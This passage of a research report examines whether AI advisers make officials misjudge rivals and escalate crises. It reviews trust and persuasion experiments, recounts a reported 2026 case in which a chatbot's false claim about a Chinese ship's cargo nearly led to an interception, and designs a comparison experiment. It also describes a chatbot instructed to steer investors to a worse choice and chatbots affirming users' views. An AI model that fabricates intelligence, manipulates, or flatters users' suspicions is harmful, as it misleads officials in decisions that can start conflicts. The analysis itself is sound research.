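Cadets switched nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as well tested as when it was described as still in testing, while the public hardly distinguished between the two. Kahn and colleagues take this as a sign that cadets' trust is better calibrated. But the well-tested advisers in the experiment were wrong as often as the others, so trusting them more did not help the cadets, though paying attention to testing is sensible outside the laboratory. An agency that described its tool as extensively tested could gain the same extra trust for the tool's readings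 of a rival, even if the tests had covered only aircraft.

### How often people followed bad advice and rejected good advice

To measure automation bias, Kahn and colleagues looked at the easier rounds, where participants could check the advice against a guide. Cadets switched to a wrong AI answer in 20 of 516 rounds and the public in 143 of 1,592. The AI was right in about half of those rounds, so these counts understate how often people switched when it was wrong. For rounds with wrong AI advice, the researchers estimated that cadets switched 8.3 per cent of the time and the public 18.2 per cent, after adjusting for practice accuracy, background in AI, attitudes to AI, age and sex.

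Kahn and colleagues probably greatly overstate how often people reject good advice. They report algorithm aversion at 44.4 per cent for cadets and 45.1 per cent for the public, far above the rates for accepting bad advice. They say they analysed only cases where the AI contradicted the participant, but their totals match the number of all easier rounds with AI advice. The count of aversion therefore seems to include people who had already given the right answer and had no reason to change it. If cadets were as accurate in these rounds as in the practice rounds, about 200 of their 229 cases of "aversion" were agreement with the AI. The study gives good evidence that cadets resist bad AI advice better than the public, but little evidence that either group rejects good advice more often than it accepts bad.

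Kahn and colleagues think West Point's training may explain the cadets' resistance, though they say they cannot prove it. In their statistical model, background in AI did not predict who followed wrong advice. Other differences between the groups could matter. The cadets volunteered from a course with 529 students, received a little course credit, and took part three years after the public, who came from nine countries. The public also scored 52 per cent in practice on a task with two possible answers, which is close to guessing, so they may have had good reason to listen to an adviser.

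### Security professionals and the AI label

Horowitz and Lin-Greenberg (2022), in *Algorithms and Influence Artificial Intelligence and Crisis Decision-Making*, studied a decision closer to the one in an escalation spiral than aircraft identification, which is a job for junior personnel. They gave US national security experts scenarios of crises between states and varied whether AI or humans had analysed the intelligence. The experts were less likely to take military action when AI had done the analysis than when humans had. Lin-Greenberg presented this research in a Cato Institute talk, *Perceptions of AI and Crisis Decision Making*, which links it to leaders' misperceptions of their rivals.

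This is the most direct evidence that AI involvement can restrain professionals. But if the experts acted less because they trusted AI analysis less, the effect would depend on the analysis's conclusion. Experts who doubted a report of an imminent attack would have reason to wait, but if they doubted a report that the brigades were on exercise, they could have reason to reinforce the border. The study also appeared a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and reading a note that AI analysed some intelligence is very different from talking to a chatbot for an hour.

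Senior officers say their trust in AI depends on how the military would use it. Lushenko (2026), in *AI, trust, and the war room*, surveyed officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges in October 2023, varying several features of an AI system at once. Officers trusted AI more in strategic deliberations when its purpose was non-lethal, when it was precise, when people kept some control and when there was international oversight. They also weighed harm to civilians and soldiers against mission success. Lushenko concludes that these officers do not defer to machines uncritically, contrary to some scholars' claims.

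However, the survey measured officers' stated trust, not whether they followed advice. Trust and influence can diverge, as they did in the *Science* experiments on sycophancy. Lushenko also notes that commanders' example affects whether subordinates adopt AI. An officer who doubts a chatbot's account of a rival may still use it because their commander does.

Members of the public also seem to prefer human advice to AI advice when they have to act. In a meta-analysis described in the American Marketing Association's *When Consumers Prefer Human Advice Over AI and What Policymakers Should Know*, this preference was strong among people deciding whether to follow advice, but faded among those who only evaluated it. An official choosing a response has to decide whether to follow advice. Many participants in surveys about AI only evaluate it, so surveys may make AI advice look more acceptable than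 it would be in a crisis.

*Public responses to disaster warnings from government versus AI* reports two online experiments with 599 residents of China. Participants trusted government warnings more than AI warnings, but when the two conflicted, they tended to follow the more severe one, partly because they expected to regret ignoring it. If officials did the same with warnings about a rival, adding an AI adviser could increase false alarms even if it produced no more of them than the human advisers did. For example, if a human and an AI adviser each wrongly predicted an attack in 20 per cent of cases, and their errors were independent, an official who always followed the more alarming prediction would act on a false warning in 36 per cent of cases.

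The comparison with floods is limited, because preparing needlessly for an attack can frighten the rival. An official who expects to regret ignoring a warning of attack may also expect to regret provoking a war, and these experiments did not include a choice between those risks.

### When the adviser can argue

The advisers in the aircraft experiments gave one-word answers, but a chatbot can explain, reply to objections and try another argument. *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making* (Greubel, Guhling and Herweg, 2026) compared a chatbot with human advisers in conversation. Participants in the online experiment at the University of Bayreuth set up a savings plan and chose between two providers of the same index fund. Each provider charged a commission on every purchase and a management fee when the participant withdrew the money.

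One provider was always better, although this was hard to see. If a participant pays *x* into the fund each period, the final sum is (*x* − commission) × (1 − management fee) × the growth of the index. Suppose provider A charges a commission of 1 and a fee of 10 per cent, while provider B charges 5 and 2 per cent. Before any growth, a payment of 100 is worth 89.1 with A and 93.1 with B. The index multiplies both sums equally, so B is better whether the market rises or falls. For payments below 50, A is better, again regardless of the market. The researchers could therefore identify every mistake without knowing how much risk a participant was willing to take.

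Some investors chose a provider without advice. Others talked to a chatbot based on GPT-5 mini or to another participant acting as a financial adviser. Each adviser had to promote a randomly drawn provider, and human advisers earned a commission if the investor chose it.

The chatbot increased the share of investors choosing the better provider by 23.6 percentage points when it promoted that provider, and reduced the share by 29.3 points when it promoted the worse one. Its influence was no weaker when it was presented as belonging to a bank with a disclosed interest in the choice. The bank's chatbot raised the share by 9.9 points more than human advisers did when promoting the better provider, and lowered it by 13.6 points more when promoting the worse one. This gap was smaller, but remained, when the human advisers said they worked in finance.

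These results let us work out when a more persuasive adviser is better. The bank's chatbot and the neutral one had similar effects, so human advice must have raised good choices by about 14 points or lowered them by about 16. The table applies these effects to advisers who differ in how often they promote the better provider.

| Adviser promotes the better provider in | Change in good choices with the chatbot | Change in good choices with a human adviser |
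|---|---|---|
| 40% of cases | −8 points | −4 points |
| 60% of cases | +2 points | +2 points |
| 80% of cases | +13 points | +8 points |

The chatbot does more good than a human adviser if both are usually right, and more harm if both are usually wrong. A chatbot that was right in 70 per cent of cases would help about as much as a human who was right in 80 per cent. If AI advice about rivals were as persuasive as this chatbot's, even a moderate bias towards hostile readings could do more damage than the same bias in a colleague, and a moderate advantage in accuracy would do more good.

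The chatbot and the human advisers used similar arguments, exchanged a similar number of messages and gave clear recommendations about equally often, though the chatbot's replies tended to be longer. Greubel and colleagues had GPT-5 mini score each conversation for persuasiveness. The chatbot scored higher, and this difference accounted for a considerable part of its advantage. But GPT-5 mini had also written the chatbot's advice, so it may have given higher scores to its own style.

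Many of the human advisers were also strangers with no particular knowledge of finance. An official's usual advisers are colleagues whose record the official can judge and who can remember the last crisis. But Greubel and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Merkle in which participants were more likely to follow investment recommendations from ChatGPT than from a financial professional. They also cite work by Yang and others in which adding a human adviser to AI advice could make customers more willing to follow it. If a ministry has staff present a chatbot's assessment, officials might therefore be more likely to accept it, even though the staff are meant to act as a check.

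Another important difference is that the experiment's chatbot was instructed to promote one provider. A chatbot that an official consults about a rival usually has no instructions to promote a particular conclusion, and its slant often comes from the official's own question. The experiment shows how strongly a chatbot can steer people when instructed to, which would matter most if a supplier or a hostile government had altered the model.

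### When nobody can check the answer

Anyone can identify an approaching aircraft with the guide and a clear picture, or compare two sets of fees with a calculator. Officials often have no such test for the motive behind a troop movement, so one who accepts a wrong account of it may have had no chance to catch the error.

The aircraft experiments contain one partial test of such a situation. In the harder rounds, the picture completely hid one of the three features, so participants could not confirm the answer. Horowitz and Kahn found that participants were about 3.5 percentage points more likely to switch after AI advice in harder rounds than in easier ones, and about 4 points more likely after human advice. Uncertainty seems to make people rely more on any adviser, without favouring AI. However, participants knew that the aircraft had a definite identity and that the adviser might have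 recognised it.

People may rely on AI differently for questions of value or interpretation. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026), a study of how people choose among AI advisers, cites earlier research suggesting that people are less willing to rely on algorithms for subjective tasks. Yet in a pilot study on ethical dilemmas, reported in *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, participants chose AI-generated advice over the alternative 57 per cent of the time. Experts chose it 55.5 per cent of the time, but there were too few of them to rule out chance. People may also prefer advice without acting on it. These findings leave open whether officials would rely on AI more or less for judgements about a rival's motives than for judgements about aircraft.

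Expertise offers only limited protection against bad AI advice when people learn the right answer too late. In *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (Morey, Rayo and Woods, 2025), 450 nursing students and a dozen nurses assessed ten past intensive-care cases with and without AI. They rated how worried they were about each patient, and the researchers knew which patients had later needed emergency care. Participants did 53 to 67 per cent better than without AI when its predictions were most accurate, but 96 to 120 per cent worse when its predictions were most misleading, even on cases they handled easily alone. They could not reliably tell when the AI was wrong.

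Those patients' charts contained evidence against the misleading predictions, and the participants were trained to read them. An analyst judging a rival's motives usually has weaker evidence to check a chatbot's account against. But the study had no human advisers, so a confident but mistaken doctor might have misled the participants just as badly.

*Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* also cites evidence that people scrutinise an AI's reasoning less when they agree with its conclusion. An official who already expects an attack may therefore miss the flaws in a weak argument that one is coming, and no later calculation will expose the mistake, whereas one would expose a mistake about the fund fees.

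Officials might learn from experience how far to trust AI on such questions, but only if they find out when it was wrong. According to Horowitz, people commonly overrate a new technology at first, then trust it too little as it improves, and eventually adjust their expectations to match its performance. For a system that identifies aircraft, thousands of test flights can show when it is wrong. A ministry that kept every chatbot assessment of a rival's motives would still have few confirmed answers to check them against, because a rival that never attacked may have been peaceful all along or may have changed its mind.

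## Observed use: militaries and governments consulting AI about rivals

Analysts and officers already consult language models at work, though most documented use concerns a rival's ships, weapons and positions, not its motives. In the best-known case, a false report about a Chinese ship's cargo nearly led US forces to board the ship in spring 2026.

### Who uses language models

By May 2024, thousands of analysts across the 18 US intelligence agencies were using Osiris, a system the CIA developed, according to Fortune (2024). Osiris summarised unclassified material and let analysts ask follow-up questions. Nand Mulchandani, then the CIA's chief technology officer, said people should treat such models as a "crazy, drunk friend", who can be insightful but also makes things up.

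The US military has since committed itself to using AI much more widely. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth released an AI Acceleration Strategy intended to create an "AI-first" force. Schuler (2026) writes in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* that the strategy includes decision support for everything from planning a campaign to striking a target. It also aims to turn intelligence into military capabilities faster. In a Carnegie Endowment discussion, a speaker who wrote a book on the Maven Smart System said that every US combatant command now has this software, which brings military data together on a map. Maven helps commanders find and track things such as a rival's brigades, but the map does not show why those brigades moved.

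*AI on the battlefield* (Desmarais, 2026) recounts media reports that US forces used Anthropic's chatbot Claude in operations in Venezuela and Iran. Anthropic refused to remove its limits on mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, so the Pentagon cancelled the contract and turned to OpenAI. Prompt tests have found large differences between models in how often they recommend force, so changing supplier could also change the advice, even though the dispute was not about how either company's models judge rivals.

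Rivals use the same products. Schuler reports that Anthropic stopped an Iran-linked user who had been using Claude to collect information on US naval forces and building targeting material from it. This makes it more plausible that two hostile governments could consult the same model and share its errors, although this user wanted to know where American ships were, not what the US government intended.

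Examples of officials asking about a rival's behaviour are harder to find. A commentary in Defense Daily describes a hypothetical student at a military college who asks GPT how China would respond to an exercise to resupply the Second Thomas Shoal, a disputed reef in the South China Sea. Its main concern is espionage, because a series of such questions would show an adversary what American officers worry about and how they reason. A rival that obtained the questions might also misread them, because an officer who wonders how China would react to an attack may type much the same words as one who is planning it.

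### The Chinese ship

Lillis and Cohen (2026) first reported the ship incident for CNN on 18 September 2026, in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*. The analyst worked for Special Operations Command Pacific, according to Raw Story's summary of CNN's report, *US military chaos as AI chatbot 'almost started a war'* (2026). During the war with Iran, the analyst asked a chatbot about intelligence related to the ship's manifest, which lists its cargo.

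According to Schuler's summary, the chatbot combined open-source information with classified signals intelligence (intercepted communications and other electronic signals) and concluded that the ship was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme. The analyst then used AI again to turn this conclusion into a standard intelligence report, which circulated within the military.

US forces began preparing to intercept the ship. Just before the operation, officials examined the report more closely, learned that AI had helped produce it and found that the chatbot had misidentified the cargo. They called off the operation, and the ship continued its voyage, according to The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship*.

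CNN relied on four unnamed people familiar with the episode, and not all of them supported every detail. The table is based on the passages of CNN's story that Slashdot reproduced in *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026).

| Claim | Who told CNN |
|---|---|
| The military made plans to intercept the ship | Four sources |
| Armed personnel were preparing to board | Two of the sources |
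| Military aircraft were in the air | One of those two and another source |
| The intelligence report was "entirely false" and "almost started a war" | One source |

The Pentagon and Special Operations Command Pacific did not respond to CNN. The news agency AFP had received no reply from US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, when it published its account, which appeared in The Straits Times as *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026). Officials do not seem to have confirmed or denied the account by early December.

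CNN also could not determine what the ship was carrying, and AFP notes that CNN did not specify the destination. Feng (2026), in *False AI-generated US intelligence highlights urgent need for China-US cooperation*, points out that CNN could not establish whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government system. US forces probably did prepare to intercept the ship, since four sources agree on this. The claim that the report almost started a war is weaker, because it comes from one person and depends on how China would have reacted.

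### How an error about cargo could start a spiral

The chatbot's mistake was about a ship's contents, so the incident is not direct evidence that AI misreads motives. But a factual error can easily lead people to misread motives. An official who believes a Chinese ship is carrying nuclear components through a war zone is likely to conclude that someone in China is helping an American enemy.

If US forces had boarded the ship and its cargo had been harmless, Chinese leaders could have seen the nuclear allegation as a pretext. American officials who still trusted the report might have dismissed China's protests as an attempt to hide smuggling. Each side would then have had a reason to respond more forcefully. The operation stopped before China had anything to respond to, so the incident was at most a possible start to an escalation spiral.

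The reaction in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times was fairly restrained. Feng quotes Shen Yi, a specialist in internet governance at Fudan University, who warned that putting speed ahead of verification is dangerous. Shen called for China and the United States to set up ways to keep technical failures from turning into security crises, which he thought possible without sharing core algorithms or military models. These comments came months after the incident, when the cause was public and nobody had boarded the ship. If a boarding had taken place, Chinese officials would have seen armed Americans on the deck without knowing that a chatbot was involved.

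### Why a finished report was hard to question

The analyst's second use of AI added no information about the ship, but it probably made the error harder to notice. The Maritime Executive describes the document as "formatted like any other". Commanders can usually assume that an analyst has weighed the evidence in an ordinary intelligence report, but this analyst had not noticed that the chatbot's conclusion was false.

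AI can make a familiar report format less trustworthy, as an invented example shows. Suppose 90 per cent of reports in a certain format used to be correct because analysts checked each one carefully. A chatbot now writes half of the reports, with little checking, and only 60 per cent of those are correct. Overall, 75 per cent are then correct, but a commander who does not know about the change will still trust the format at 90 per cent. The commander will trust the chatbot's reports too much and, after learning of the problem, may trust the carefully checked ones too little.

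Commanders would have known which claim to check first if a label had stated that a chatbot identified the cargo. The Pentagon's principles for responsible AI already require military systems to be traceable. But Schuler reports that CNN found different parts of the military and the intelligence agencies using different systems and safety procedures, with no single standard for verifying AI-generated information.

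The Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* warns that governments may keep AI out of the decision to launch nuclear weapons but still use it in the sensors and intelligence systems that inform leaders, which could give those leaders false confidence in what they know. In the ship incident, which involved a conventional operation, people likewise made every decision to act but based those decisions on a chatbot's mistake.

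People also stopped the operation. This is reassuring if they looked at the report again as part of a routine check before every boarding, which would probably catch similar errors in future. If they looked again only because one official happened to be suspicious, the next error might get through. The check also worked because the claim was about physical objects rather than China's motives, so officials could compare it with other evidence.

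### What an unaided analyst might have done

An analyst without a chatbot might have looked up each item on the manifest, asked a specialist in nuclear equipment or decided that the evidence was too weak to report. Any of these would have prevented the false alarm. But the analyst might have made the same mistake, since many pumps, valves and metals have uses in both factories and nuclear programmes.

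People made a very similar error without a language model in 1993, when the US government accused the Chinese container ship Yinhe of carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. American forces followed the ship for weeks, until an inspection in Saudi Arabia found no such chemicals on board. That false belief lasted much longer than the one in 2026 apparently did.

Human checking can also be poor. The Decoder reported on AI-assisted strikes in which the US military missed a note identifying a target as a school. The article cites the retired general Jack Shanahan, who said there is no excuse for a command that fails to verify its intelligence. He also said the military targeting profession had withered over two decades of counterterrorism, and that by 2017 he could barely find people for the work. If there are too few people to check a chatbot's answers, there would also be too few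 to catch an unaided analyst's mistakes.

The analyst's wording could also have affected the result. If the question already suggested nuclear components, the analyst's own suspicion may have been partly to blame, and a colleague asked the same question might have shared that suspicion.

AI's largest effect may have been to speed up the work. A chatbot can search for information, interpret it and format the result in minutes, which leaves less time for an analyst to have second thoughts or for a colleague to ask where a claim came from. The incident is consistent with this explanation, but confirming it would require knowing how long the same analyst would have taken alone.

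### A forecast of war with Iran

In the World Peace Foundation's *Should President Trump Have Consulted Claude on Iran?*, Alex de Waal, a research professor at Tufts University, describes a case in which AI advised more caution. He asked Claude to write a 2,000-word memo from the national security adviser to the president on what could happen if the United States joined Israel in attacking Iran, starting with the assassination of the Supreme Leader. He told Claude to use only public material from 26 February 2026 or earlier, before the attack.

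Claude wrote the memo in about four minutes. It estimated a 40 to 50 per cent chance of a prolonged regional war, a 35 to 45 per cent chance of a stalemate that strengthened Iran's hardliners, and a 10 to 15 per cent chance of a rapid collapse of the Iranian government. It described a deal with factions of the Revolutionary Guards as speculative. Claude predicted that Iran would move to close the Strait of Hormuz, activate its allied militias and strike American and Gulf facilities without waiting for the military situation to become clear.

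The memo also warned that Israel and the United States wanted different outcomes. Israel might accept years of fighting and the collapse of the Iranian state, but the United States needed a stable successor government and could not sustain a long war with the strait closed. Claude urged the administration to consider alternatives, including covert sabotage and sanctions, before deciding.

None of these alternatives was conciliatory. Claude advised caution because an attack would have serious consequences, while still treating Iran as an adversary that would retaliate hard. The memo is therefore an example of advice that could prevent escalation without interpreting a rival's motives more charitably.

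De Waal wrote the essay after the attack, so it is hard to know how much Claude foresaw. He checked that all the sources Claude cited dated from 26 February or earlier, but a model that knew how the war had gone could still have chosen old sources that pointed to the right outcome. A fairer test would use a model whose training ended before the attack and that had no internet access.

The prompt may also have encouraged caution, since it mentioned risks twice and included no question about possible benefits. A president who wanted to attack could have asked for the strongest case for joining Israel and received a very different memo.

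De Waal does not know what advice Marco Rubio, the national security adviser, gave Trump, or whether Trump followed it. If Rubio gave the same warnings as Claude, Claude would have added little, and if Trump ignored Rubio's warnings, he might have ignored Claude's too. The essay shows that a model can produce a cautious memo on a real crisis, but not whether the memo would have changed the decision.

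### A company's claim about Ukraine

The AI company Rhombus Power says its system predicted Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine with 80 per cent certainty four months in advance, according to Fortune's *U.S. intelligence agencies were using generative AI 3 years before ChatGPT* (2024). If this is true, the system identified an aggressive state when many people still doubted that it would attack. Such a warning could help a government avoid a deterrence failure.

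The claim comes from the company selling the system, and one correct forecast is weak evidence of accuracy. If the system had given each of ten possible invasions an 80 per cent chance and only the invasion of Ukraine happened, its estimates were far too high, because about eight should have happened. The company could still advertise the same success. Assessing the system's accuracy would require all the forecasts it made over the same period, including the wrong ones.

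Human analysts were also worried. In early November 2021, less than four months before the invasion, CIA director William Burns went to Moscow to warn Russian leaders against an attack. The forecast may therefore have matched what American intelligence already suspected. Correctly predicting an attack also does not explain the motive for it.

### Advice that superiors would not welcome

A chatbot's answers can also embarrass the institution using it. Futurism's *Strike One* describes a Reddit post in which a US military chatbot called an order to kill two survivors of a strike "unambiguously illegal". A news outlet then found a military source who had received a similar answer from the chatbot.

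The chatbot's answer favoured restraint and contradicted the officers who had carried out the strike. However, the person who asked may already have thought the strike was illegal, in which case the chatbot might simply have agreed with them. The question was also about the law, which is written down, whereas a rival's intentions usually are not. The answer also came after the strike, too late to prevent it.

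### Which cases become public

The ship incident shows that a chatbot's mistake can reach military commanders and lead them to prepare an operation, but not how often this happens. One such error in 500 AI-assisted reports would be alarming, while one in 500,000 might be better than analysts manage alone. The Maritime Executive reports that CNN's sources said comparable errors had occurred before. Neither the total number of AI-assisted reports nor the error rate of unaided analysts is public.

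The cases that become public are also a biased sample. Aircraft took off and armed personnel prepared to board the Chinese ship, so many people knew something had gone wrong, and some of them told reporters. If a chatbot had instead persuaded an analyst that a suspicious cargo was ordinary machinery, no report would have circulated, no aircraft would have taken off, and the analyst might have forgotten the conversation.

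Suppose AI advice made 10 crises worse and calmed 40. If half of the harmful cases leaked, but only one in 40 of the helpful ones did, the public would hear of five harmful cases and one helpful one, so AI advice would look dangerous even though it had calmed most of the crises.

Journalists also have more reason to report a mistake if AI was involved. An analyst who misread a manifest without using AI would probably be reprimanded, and the mistake would be less likely to make international news. Comparing news reports of AI errors with news reports of human errors would therefore make AI look worse than it is.

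Other pressures make AI look better. Companies advertise their successful forecasts and have little reason to publish the failures. Governments classify embarrassing errors, many of which may stay secret for decades. False reassurance is especially easy to miss, because an official who wrongly dismisses a threat suffers no consequences if the rival does not act. If the rival does attack, investigators looking for missed warnings may discover the chatbot's part in the mistake.

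An agency could reduce these biases by recording every consultation about a rival before anyone knows the outcome, along with what the official believed before and after reading the AI's answer. The record would include uneventful cases as well as near-disasters. It would still not show what the official would have concluded after consulting a colleague instead of a chatbot.

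## The experiment that would compare AI with human advisers

Researchers could compare AI with human advisers by randomly assigning people to consult either a language model or a person about a rival's motives, then measuring how far each group escalates. No published study appears to have done this.

*The Foreign Policy AI Evaluation Gap* (Pozniak and Sania, 2026) searched 79,954 research records from 2018 to April 2026 for evaluations of AI in foreign policy and found only 12. Seven used strategy games such as Diplomacy. The other five included the wargames by Rivera and Lamparth and their colleagues, in which nobody consulted a language model before deciding. The search covered only titles and abstracts, and governments may have run classified tests.

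### The closest existing studies

Christopher Whyte ran two large crisis simulations with military and policy professionals, who worked without AI, with AI as a decision aid, or with AI that had authority to act. According to the VCU Wilder School, where Whyte teaches, participants hesitated and asked for more intelligence when AI was in charge, but behaved much as people do in crises without AI when it was a tactical aid. None of the three conditions included a human adviser.

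An experiment about charity did compare AI with human advisers. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) asked people how they would divide a £97 lottery prize between themselves and a malaria charity. Participants discussed the choice with ChatGPT or another participant, or decided without advice. Average donations were £25.80 after AI advice, £28.30 after human advice and £30.40 without advice. These differences could easily be due to chance. By a rough calculation, AI advice could have lowered donations by as much as £10 compared with no advice, or raised them by £1. People still rated the AI as much more convincing than the human advisers.

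The model's own decisions were also a poor guide to its advice. When Maier and colleagues asked the model to make the donation decision itself, it gave the whole prize to charity in all 20 attempts. When it advised people, it suggested an average of £36.70, almost the same as the human advisers' £35.90. Models that launch nuclear strikes when they play a country's leader might likewise advise a person to act quite differently.

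People can also consult AI while playing against each other. In *Choose Your Agent* (2026), 243 people played a bargaining game with a model that advised them, commented on their plans or acted for them. A game in which players judge a rival's motives could use a similar setup.

### A game in which the researchers know the motive

Two players could each run a fictional state. Each would learn from a secret instruction whether their own state is defensive or aggressive, but would not know their rival's type. In each of five rounds, they would set their forces at a level from 0 to 5, where 0 to 2 counts as holding back and 3 to 5 as arming.

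The payments would give players a reason to act according to their type. A defensive player would earn 4 points if both sides held back, 3 for arming alone, 2 if both armed and 1 for holding back alone, as in the stag hunt. An aggressive player would earn 4 for arming alone and 3 if both sides held back, with the other payments unchanged. Chupilkin's games use this same order of preferences.

Players would see short reports instead of each other's numbers. The report "Several brigades have moved towards the border" could describe level 2 or level 4, so a player would have to judge what the movement meant. A fixed rule would choose the reports, because a referee with more freedom adds noise. In *Thumb on the scale*, Epstein (2026) had AI judges rule twice on the same 378 moves with the same dice rolls. The second ruling changed 3 to 6 per cent of outcomes when the judge could only adjust a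 rulebook's number, but 14 to 16 per cent when the judge chose the number freely.

The first report would describe a movement from before the game, so that all groups started with the same evidence. Suppose that 40 per cent of the rivals facing defensive players are aggressive, and that the report about brigades appears for 60 per cent of aggressive rivals and 40 per cent of defensive ones. A player who reads it should put the chance that the rival is aggressive at 50 per cent. Each player and adviser would have a file of past movements by both types of state, and a careful reader could work out the 50 per cent figure from it. Anyone who answered 80 per cent would be overreacting, even if the rival turned out to be aggressive.

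### Six groups of players

All players would record a first judgement of their rival, and those with an adviser would then consult it before the first and third rounds. Both players in a pair would belong to the same group.

| Group | What the player gets | Most useful comparison |
|---|---|---|
| No adviser | The file and two minutes to decide | Baseline for people who would otherwise decide alone |
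| Extra time | The file and ten minutes to decide | With no adviser: the effect of thinking for longer |
| Human expert | Ten minutes of text chat with a specialist | With extra time: the effect of human advice |
| Default model | Ten minutes of text chat with a model on its ordinary settings | With extra time: the effect of AI advice. With the human expert: the effect of replacing the person |
| Agreeing model | The same, but the model has instructions to support the player's first judgement | With the default model: the effect of more sycophancy |
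| Alternatives model | The same, but the model has instructions to give the best defensive and aggressive explanations | With the default model: the effect of hearing other explanations |

The extra-time group would separate the effect of advice from the effect of dwelling on a rival's motives, which can make people more suspicious, as in Kramer's experiment. Comparing the default-model group with the no-adviser group would show the combined effect of advice and time, which an official deciding whether to use a chatbot would also want to know.

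The two groups with special instructions would test whether any harm comes from AI advice in general or from a particular way of giving it, since short instructions made a large difference in Elbaum and Panter's simulated crisis. The alternatives model would test the Carnegie Endowment paper's argument that AI could challenge leaders' assumptions. The Behavioural Insights Team's *How can LLMs reduce our own biases* (2025) is a precedent. It randomly assigned about 4,000 British and American adults to no LLM access or one of three kinds of access, including a "reflective" version.

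A seventh group could consult an expert who also uses the model. Pozniak and Sania recommend comparing people alone, models alone and the two together. Having the model play this game alone would show how far its choices differ from those of the people it advises.

### Why escalation alone would mislead

The experiment would need four main measures: error in judging the rival's intent, confidence, escalation against defensive rivals, and under-reaction to aggressive ones. Escalation here means a defensive player arms at least once against a defensive rival. Under-reaction means a defensive player never arms, even though its aggressive rival does.

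The invented figures below show what researchers would miss if they counted only escalation. Each row covers 100 defensive and 100 aggressive rivals, and all the aggressive ones arm.

| Adviser | Players who arm against a defensive rival | Players who fail to arm against an aggressive rival | Overall share who arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40 | 40 | 50% |
| Tells the two types apart better | 20 | 20 | 50% |
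| Always calming | 20 | 60 | 30% |
| Always alarming | 60 | 20 | 70% |

The second adviser halves both kinds of error but does not change overall escalation. The calming adviser would look best if escalation were the only measure, although it leaves 60 players undefended against an aggressor.

Researchers could measure the error in judging intent by squaring the difference between a player's stated chance of aggression and the truth, which is 1 for an aggressive rival and 0 for a defensive one. A player who believes the chance is 50 per cent would expect a squared error of 0.25 for saying so and 0.34 for saying 80 per cent, so paying players more for lower squared errors would reward honest answers. The same answers would reveal overconfidence if, for example, noticeably fewer than four in five of the players who say 80 per cent face an aggressive rival.

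Escalation can also occur without misperception, for example if a defensive player arms out of boredom or to punish an earlier move. An escalation would therefore count as a spiral only if two defensive players both armed, each after judging the other to be aggressive. The researchers would report how often spirals occurred and the highest level the two sides reached.

### How many people it would take

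Suppose that 40 per cent of players with a human expert arm against a defensive rival, and the researchers want to detect a rise to 50 per cent with the default model. They want an 80 per cent chance of detecting it, and a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm if there is no real difference. If players' choices are independent, the number needed in each group is

*(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.4 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.5) ÷ 0.1² ≈ 385*

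The first bracket reflects the chosen risks of error, the second reflects the random variation in the two groups, and 0.1 is the difference to detect. But the two players in a pair react to each other, so their choices are not independent. If the correlation between their choices is 0.5, each group needs 1.5 times as many people, which is 578, or 289 pairs.

Smaller effects require much larger groups. Detecting a rise from 40 to 45 per cent would take about 1,530 players per group if they are independent, or 2,300 if they play in pairs. Testing several comparisons also raises the risk of a false alarm. Using a stricter threshold for each of three main comparisons would reduce that risk but raise the basic group size from 385 to 513. Naming one main comparison in advance, such as the default model against the human expert, would avoid this increase.

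The 578 people per group include only defensive players facing defensive rivals. To detect the same 10-point rise in under-reaction against aggressive rivals, each group needs another 385 defensive players, each with an aggressive opponent. Those 770 people bring the total to 1,348 per group, or 8,088 across six groups. A computer script could play the aggressive rivals and reduce the total to 5,778, but a script could not respond to threats and reassurance as a person would.

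The human experts' time may be the tightest limit. Each of 963 defensive players would consult an expert for 20 minutes in all, for a total of 321 hours, or 16 hours for each of 20 experts. Players who share an expert may also make similar choices. If each expert advised 29 of the 578 players, even a correlation of 0.02 between those choices would increase the required group size by more than half. Hiring more experts would reduce this problem. The AI groups have a similar weakness, because a result from one model may not apply to others.

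### Making the two kinds of advice comparable

Giving AI and human advisers equal time does not ensure that they provide equal amounts of information. In the charity experiment, the AI wrote an average of 525 words per conversation and the human advisers wrote 64.5, although the human conversations lasted about a minute longer. The AI also affirmed what the person wanted to do in 87 per cent of conversations, compared with 47 per cent for the human advisers. A difference in escalation could therefore come from the amount of advice, its tone or its quality.

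The main comparison should probably let the model write more than the experts, because speed is a large part of why officials use AI. Researchers could add a smaller group in which the model's replies are no longer than the experts'. The experts and the model should have the same file and no internet access. The aircraft experiments avoided such differences by using labelled one-word advice, which ruled out conversation.

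Players must also believe that their human adviser is human. Maier and colleagues promised participants that the study involved no deception, but only 64 per cent of those talking to a person believed they were. A short video greeting before the text chat would help, though it might also make the adviser seem warmer.

Participants assigned no adviser might secretly ask their own chatbots. If a fifth of them did so, and their chatbots had the same effect as the default model, a true difference of 10 points would be measured as 8. Supervised sessions would prevent most of this. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) instead makes outside advice part of the experiment by testing whether participants will enter a code within a time limit to get it.

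### Whether one side or both should consult

If both players consult the same kind of adviser, the experiment can show how the advice affects a whole exchange, as in the reaction model. This design also needs 578 people per group, compared with 770 (385 pairs) if only one player in each pair had an adviser and provided data.

But when both players consult, a player may escalate because of bad advice or because the rival's adviser has already made the rival more aggressive. The judgement after the first report separates these causes, since neither player has acted yet. Adding some pairs in which only one player has an adviser would show how far the effect spreads to the rival.

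In the default-model group, both players would talk to copies of one model, while two players with human experts would usually each have a different expert. Comparing pairs who use one model with pairs who use two different models would measure the effect of both advisers making the same errors. The players should not know what kind of adviser their rival has, because people may react differently to a rival they believe is using AI.

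### Historical cases and changing models

A real crisis would be a poor test, because the model's training data may include how it ended. Changing the countries' names may not help if the sequence of events is recognisable. Researchers could write new cases and, before the experiment, ask the model which real crisis each one resembles. If the model repeatedly named the same crisis for a case, they could rewrite that case.

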